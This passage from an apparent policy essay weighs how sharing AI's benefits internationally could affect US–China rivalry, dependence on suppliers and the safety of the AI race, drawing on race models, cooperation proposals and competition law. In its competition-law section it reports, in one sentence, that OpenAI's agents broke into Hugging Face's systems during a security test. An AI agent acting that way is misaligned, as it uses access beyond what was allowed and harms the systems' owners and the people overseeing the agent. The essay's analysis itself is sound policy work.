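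The other common demand is for access that cannot be taken away. In Geneva, less than a week after Anthropic's Fable model became available again, Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. The United States would probably not promise this without a national security exception, so a country that wants certainty would have to ask for a copy of the model.

### When access becomes pressure

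The most serious objection to benefit sharing is that it gives the leader a way to coerce the countries it helps, even if the leader had no bad intentions at the start. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by asking whether a proposal would make someone better or worse off than in the normal course of events. When a company first offers a ministry a cheap AI service, the ministry can refuse and be no worse off. Five years later, when the tax office runs on the service, the normal course of events includes having it, and the supplier can make a threat just by mentioning that the contract is up for renewal.

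The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how governments use this kind of position when a network depends on a few central points. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure. AI has even fewer central points, since a handful of companies make the best chips and rent out most of the computing power.

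A leading country can most easily cut off access to rented models, but it cannot take back downloaded models or the training it has given engineers. Chips already in a country keep working, though their owner needs spare parts, software updates and eventually replacements. Xi's training places are therefore among the safest offers, while the weather system's safety depends on where it runs. A country that gets its storm warnings from a server in Beijing could lose them in a dispute, so it would be wise to ask for its own copy of the system.

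Leaders will probably rarely use this power openly, because a cut-off costs the supplier revenue and frightens its other customers, as Washington found in June. Influence more often works through generosity. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59% when the country wins a two-year seat on the UN Security Council, and falls back almost as soon as it leaves. A government that knows this may vote to please its donors without being threatened.

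Poor countries don't become independent by refusing the offer, because a country without AI of its own has to buy it from someone, usually on worse terms. The objection about dependence therefore doesn't rule out sharing, and is better used as a reason to prefer gifts that the giver cannot take back.

### Solidarity or influence

The American export programme is openly a business arrangement, not an act of solidarity: the customer pays, the seller profits and the stated purpose is dominance. It can still do a great deal of good, as Boeing's aircraft have done for people in countries that could never build their own.

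China's case is more mixed. In Shanghai, Xi used the language of solidarity, speaking of a "symphony of global cooperation" and of preventing "historical injustice in AI". The weather system may be a low-cost example of that solidarity. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, and an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". China also gains customers, partners in setting standards and goodwill at the UN. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, was franker about his country's motives. He expects WAICO membership to help promote Russian products in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026).

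The design of the UN's proposed fund comes closest to solidarity, because contributors would pay into a common pool and could not easily steer the money to their own exporters. That probably makes the fund harder to finance. The Chinese and Emirati governments can each point to a foreign policy gain from money they spend themselves, but they would get a smaller one from contributing to the pool.

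Most of what is on offer is therefore competition for influence, though a small part is help that would make sense without it. One test of motive is whether the offer would continue if the rival disappeared. Subsidised exports and rival organisations probably would not last long. Weather warnings might, because they cost so little.

### Whether two rival suppliers help

Recipients don't need a supplier to have pure motives if they can use a rival's offer to bargain for better terms. Development lending provides some evidence that this works. The economist Diego Hernandez studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans when a country was also receiving Chinese aid. But fewer conditions can leave the population worse off, because some conditions, such as audit requirements, protect people. Similarly, an AI supplier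 that fears losing a contract may stop asking a police ministry how it plans to use the system.

The gain from competition between suppliers also tends to come before a country signs a contract. Suppose an American system is worth 100 a year to a country and a Chinese one 80, and each costs 20 to supply. A lone American supplier could charge nearly 100. If a Chinese rival will sell at cost, which would leave the country 60 better off than with no system, the American supplier can charge no more than 40. Now suppose the country chooses the American system and rebuilds its offices around it, so that switching would cost 50. The Chinese offer would then leave the country only 10 better off, and the American price could rise to 90. The supplier may take the extra 50 as votes or mining rights instead of money. A government should therefore agree on later prices and the terms for leaving before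 it signs.

Rival suppliers may also insist on exclusivity. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, but only after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The Emirates benefited from the rivalry by giving up one of the rival suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would build a national AI system on Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. Washington had just warned that using those chips anywhere might break American export rules.

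Kazakhstan has so far managed to join both sides, signing up to Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. Kazakhstan has minerals that both the United States and China want, and it shares a long border with China, so each country has a reason to tolerate Kazakhstan's ties with the other.

Countries such as Togo and Sudan have much less to bargain with. They can offer a signature on an agreement and a vote at the UN, which may get them some training places and a weather system but is unlikely to get them a data centre. Rivalry between the United States and China will bring them more than a single dominant supplier would, but probably much less than it brings the Emirates. The size of the UN's fund matters more to them than which country wins, and neither the United States nor China gains much by paying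 into it.

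## Would an agreement to share make the race for leadership less dangerous?

The United States and China would have a better reason to share AI's benefits if sharing made their own race safer. Racing means putting in more effort, or taking more risk, than one would if a rival were not close behind. How hard rivals race depends mainly on the gap between what the winner and the loser get, and an agreement to share narrows that gap. A tournament that pays $900 to the winner and $800 to the loser gives players less reason to cheat than one that pays $200 to the winner and nothing to the loser, even though the first tournament's prizes are much larger.

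### An illustration with two rivals

Suppose, for illustration, that two equally capable companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If a company spends x, its rival spends y, and winning is worth G more than losing, one more unit of spending adds G × y/(x+y)² to the company's expected winnings. The company keeps spending until that gain falls to one unit, the cost of the extra spending. Because the rivals are equal, each spends a quarter of G.

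With no sharing, the gap between winning and losing is 100, so each company spends 25, has an even chance of the prize and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. Together the two companies spend 50 on the race, half the value of the prize. The other rows of the table show three ways of sharing 40 of the 100.

| Arrangement | Gap between winning and losing | Each rival spends | Each rival expects after costs | Outsiders get |
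|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 split equally between the rivals | 60 | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| 40 given to outsiders | 60 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| 20 split between the rivals, 20 given to outsiders | 60 | 15 | 25 | 20 |

If the rivals split 40 between them, each has 20 for certain and an even chance of the remaining 60, and each saves 10 in effort. Giving the 40 to outsiders reduces effort just as much but leaves each rival 10 worse off. Rivals therefore gain by sharing with each other and lose by sharing with outsiders, but they can do both without ending up worse off if they give outsiders no more than they split between themselves.

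When all 40 goes to outsiders, the outsiders gain 40 and the two rivals together lose 20. The outsiders could give the rivals something worth more than 20 and still be better off, so a bargain could benefit both sides. Poor countries are unlikely to pay in money, but they could guard chips against smuggling or adopt safety rules that the leaders want.

A company that is already ahead gains less from an equal split. Suppose each unit of the leader's effort counts three times as much as its rival's. Both then spend 18.75, the leader wins three times out of four, and the leader expects 56.25 against the rival's 6.25. If they split 40 equally, the leader expects 53.75 and the rival 23.75, so the leader would refuse. If the leader takes 25 of the 40 and the rival 15, the leader expects 58.75 and the rival 18.75, and both do better than without a deal. So a leader that asks for the larger part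 of a common pool isn't necessarily bargaining in bad faith.

### Racing by cutting safety

In the illustration, effort costs only money. In an AI race, a company can also get ahead by skipping safety work, which puts everyone at risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.

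Only the winning team's safety level, s, affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If this value is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

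With two teams, μ = 0.5 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. It falls to 50% if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.25. With five teams and full enmity, it is 90%. These percentages depend on invented inputs, but the risk in the model clearly falls as enmity does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

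*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds to this model a pledge that the winner will give away a share τ of the prize. The variable d measures how bad the companies find the donation compared with a disaster, on the same scale as e. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If the companies value the donation half as much as winning, so that d = 0.5, a 40% pledge lowers enmity from 1 to 0.75. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 67%. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.125 to about 0.17, because the prize is more likely to survive. Rivals can therefore gain even by giving to outsiders when a disaster would destroy the prize.

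A pledge to share makes the race less dangerous only if the companies care about the recipients. If they place no value on the donation, d is 1 and the pledge does not change enmity. The winner has less to gain from rushing but also less to lose in a disaster, and the two effects cancel.

The pledge must also be large. Removing all the risk in the two-team example would take a pledge of about 86%, though a pledge of that size would quadruple each company's expected payoff. A 1% pledge, the lowest nonzero rate in the illustrative windfall clause, would reduce the chance of disaster from 75% to 74.9%. A clause designed to make the race safer would therefore need a much higher rate than one designed to raise money for the world.

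The clause would take effect only once every rival had signed, so that companies would not wait for one another to sign first. Companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, and they often still gain when they already know who is ahead.

### Racing by moving faster

A company can also race by putting more of its compute into research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Moving faster improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe.

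Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule holding all three to the pace that is best for them jointly would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%.

Gan also works out what would happen if the companies chose their own pace but a lottery decided which one got the prize. They would slow down to 55 months without any rule, and the probability would fall to 12%. An agreement to split the prize equally would have the same effect on a company that cares about its average gain, because arriving first would bring no extra share. In this model, sharing the prize achieves most of what a treaty on speed would, but not all of it, because each company still ignores the danger its own speed creates for the others.

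Partial sharing helps too. If two-thirds of the prize went to outsiders, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If the companies split that two-thirds among themselves instead, the probability would be lower, between 33% and 49% by Gan's equations. In this model, giving money to outsiders reduces racing even if the companies don't care about the recipients, because each company also has a business that a catastrophe would destroy. Sharing the prize probably reduces racing more for a company with a lot to lose than for a start-up that has staked everything on winning.

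The result depends on how dangerous the race is. If racing carried a 25% probability of catastrophe, the lottery would close 69% of the distance between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. Many people would consider even 25% an overestimate. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, and the model can't reproduce the assumed race if the probability is below about 12%.

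Sharing the technology would slow the race even more than sharing the prize, if the sharing were complete. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The companies would then choose the pace a common rule would set, without needing the rule. The model leaves out that real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals read what they publish.

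Restraint by one company achieves much less. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. Gan is equally doubtful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, which may make their systems safer, but they said nothing about speed and did not change the prize for winning the race.

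*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The researchers had expected the level of danger and the participants' appetite for risk to affect these choices, but the data supported neither expectation. People's early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained the unsafe choices better. Company directors may behave differently from the participants, but the finding is a reason to prefer an agreement that guarantees something to whoever is behind over another warning about the risks.

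### What makes rivals keep a bargain

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe safety as a collective action problem. Every company would prefer that all of them were careful, yet each has a reason to rush. The three researchers, who worked at OpenAI at the time, list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- each company trusts the others to cooperate;
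- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates, which they call shared upside;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that cheats alone gains little;
- everyone loses a lot if everyone cheats.

Benefit sharing can change several of these at once, as another invented example shows. A company gets 60 if it and its rival are both careful, 20 if both rush, 80 if it rushes alone and 0 if it is careful alone. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so even complete trust doesn't help. Now suppose both have put money into a common pool, and a company that rushes alone forfeits 30, of which 10 goes to its careful rival. Rushing alone now brings 50, and being careful alone brings 10. Each company then does better by being careful if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful too.

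Sharing the benefits narrows the gap between winning and losing the race, but it punishes cheating only if companies that cheat can lose their share.

An agreement to share needs someone who can penalise those who break it. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples of industries regulating themselves. The nuclear operators' institute inspects power plants and has an agreement with the government regulator, which can impose sanctions. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, lacks that backing and has a weaker reputation.

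Sharing may not be the only way to persuade countries to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not always a country's better choice, because racers overestimate what they would win, overlook the dangers that haste creates for themselves, and make their opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a government has a selfish reason to slow down even if others offer it nothing. But a government that slows down could lose a great deal if the argument is wrong, so many will still want something in return.

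### What an agreement cannot divide

Rivals can split profits or the income from a new medicine, but not a military lead, because its value lies in the other side not having it. If half of the prize in the two-rival illustration were a military advantage, splitting 40% of the rest would leave a gap of 80, and each rival would still spend 20. Governments that race mainly for security will therefore respond less to sharing than companies that race for customers.

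Slowing the race also delays the cures and cheaper models that racing produces and people hope to share, a drawback that both the illustration and Gan's calculation leave out. In Gan's main case, the common rule delays the end of the period by more than four years. That delay would be well worth accepting to avoid a 75% chance of catastrophe, but much less clearly so if the true chance were 2%, especially for patients waiting for a treatment.

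The winner might also break its promise, because nobody may be strong enough by then to enforce it. The best protection is to hand over as much as possible before anyone knows who has won. For example, companies could give shares in themselves to a common fund, or governments could place money with a neutral country that returns it only to those that have kept the agreement. Neither method works for sharing access to an AI system that doesn't yet exist.

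### Three proposed bargains

Researchers and company leaders have proposed three main ways to use AI's benefits to encourage cooperation. A leader could offer access in return for safety commitments. The United States could build frontier AI jointly with its allies, as Belfield proposes. A coalition of democracies could take the lead and offer the benefits to countries that support it, as Dario Amodei has suggested.

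| Bargain | Members | What is exchanged | How anyone would check | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for safety commitments | Leading states and any country willing to accept the terms | Use of strong models, compute, training or money, in return for safety rules and a promise not to spread dangerous capabilities | Inspection and audits, with access as the thing to lose | Countries that refuse the terms or lack the staff to carry them out |
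| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and AI companies | Advanced chips and a part in a joint project, in return for safeguards | A register of chips, random audits and reports from data centres | China and other adversaries until the last stage |
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies first, then a widening group | AI's benefits, in return for support for the coalition | Mainly the coalition's control of chips and access | Authoritarian rivals until they stop competing |

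**Access for safety commitments** is the most open of the three. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to compliance with safety protocols, and Adan and colleagues add that countries with little AI capacity would need preparation before they could take part. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues sketch two bodies that could run such a system. One would distribute access to advanced AI, much as Gavi distributes vaccines, and the other would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. They doubt that states would easily join the standards body, but suggest that shared access might persuade them to.

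Cullen O'Keefe, who helped devise the windfall clause, has proposed a similar coalition called Chips for Peace. Its members would regulate AI at home, keep dangerous systems from spreading and share benefits to make up for the cost of the rules.

An agreement to share AI's benefits with countries that stop building their own advanced models would do little to reduce racing unless China joined, and cheap access to American models would hardly persuade China to stop. The United States would also have to offer some power over the strongest systems, such as a vote on their use or a copy of their weights. Rewarding countries for stopping could also encourage others to start programmes so they could claim the reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries. To avoid rewarding new programmes,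 a leader could offer the same terms to countries that never had one.

**The allied partnership** relies on controlling chips. Under Belfield's plan, governments would first require companies to assess the risks of large training runs, protect their models from theft and report how they use their data centres. An international agency would check that national rules were adequate, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would then run frontier training together at a few well-guarded sites, starting with a pilot and later absorbing the remaining projects. They would seek agreements with adversaries last.

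Training runs are easier to watch than many kinds of weapons work. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. One proposed check is to send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. This assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if it didn't.

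Merging allied projects would reduce the number of racers but might not make the race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. If an allied project convinced China that losing would be a disaster, the increased enmity could cancel out the benefit of having fewer teams.

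The coalition Amodei proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* would try to end the race by winning it. Democracies would secure an advantage by scaling up quickly and restricting their adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with more and more countries in return for support, an arrangement Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. Eventually their adversaries would do better to give up competing and accept the same offer.

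The race model also supports this. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. A leader with a large enough lead takes no risks, however much it dislikes its rival. So a race can become safer because the leader is further ahead or because losing matters less. Amodei's plan relies on a large lead as long as the rivals refuse the offer.

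The lead would have to be large, though, and American models are only months ahead. While the coalition tried to extend that lead, its adversaries would see that they had more to lose by falling behind and would have more reason to rush. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. He thinks companies are closer to building general AI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the coalition could win the race and be unable to control the AI it had built.

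Governments may be too slow for any of these bargains. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

### Inspection, and the countries outside

Askell and colleagues point out that rivals can't respond to a breach of a safety agreement unless it's clear what counts as one. An agreement to limit compute would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a company has been careful enough. But a company that secretly exceeded its limit would gain as much as it would from racing openly.

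Inspection can also make a race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is 75% when neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 83% when both teams know both. Teams that learn they are nearly tied take fewer safety precautions. An inspector could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each side had kept to the limit. The coded challenge to chips works this way, since it shows the auditor whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing.

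A leader will also worry that the bargain will cost it the lead. The leader could begin by sharing things that wouldn't help a rival catch up, such as digital infrastructure and applications for poorer countries, which Dennis and colleagues think governments could fund immediately. The two sides could then exchange larger concessions in small, reversible steps. For example, China might stop using one data centre for large training runs while the United States approved one shipment of chips. Reversible steps build trust, but they let either side resume the race.

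Countries outside a coalition may refuse to deal with it at all. Most contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) are Chinese, although a Cambridge researcher helped to lead the work. They say export controls and zero-sum thinking make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety, and they want a system centred on the United Nations. China has an interest in this argument because the controls are aimed at it. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that racing would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

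Whether an agreement to share makes the race less dangerous depends heavily on the coalition's entry conditions. The Chinese Communist Party could accept inspection of its data centres without giving up power, but it couldn't meet a condition that members be democracies. A coalition that wants to slow its main rival should therefore set conditions about how countries build and use AI, even if it would also like them to change their governments.

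### Competition law

Companies in the same country have a further problem, because agreeing to compete less is often illegal. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if necessary.

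On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies had agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

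The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company deciding on its own to slow down. If they win, the law will allow companies to slow down alone but forbid them from agreeing to slow down together. Restraint by one company is the kind that achieves least in Gan's model, and the employees' statement in July described intense pressure on companies not to slow down alone.

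Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages safety cooperation and that officials should give companies clearer protection. It quotes one leading company that expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The company would need its competitors' cooperation to check whether they had.

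American law is already more lenient toward some kinds of cooperation between companies. Under guidance that Gan cites, the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. That distinction would be sensible, but it wouldn't protect companies that agreed to share the gains from winning the race.

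Competition law is most likely to forbid the sharing of profits among rivals. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had pooled their profits, partly because pooling gave them less reason to compete. A profit pool meant to improve AI safety would have that effect as its purpose. A company that decides on its own to give some of its profits to outsiders runs much less legal risk. A windfall clause that takes effect only when every rival signs is harder to classify, because it is an agreement among competitors to give money away.

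Congress could make an exception. In 1970, the year after the Tucson ruling, it allowed newspapers to combine their business operations if one of them was failing. A similar law for AI could let companies pool part of their profits, with a judge or regulator checking that they still competed on price. Congress could also require the companies to give outsiders at least as much as they shared with one another. In the two-rival example, the companies could do that and be no worse off than if they had raced.
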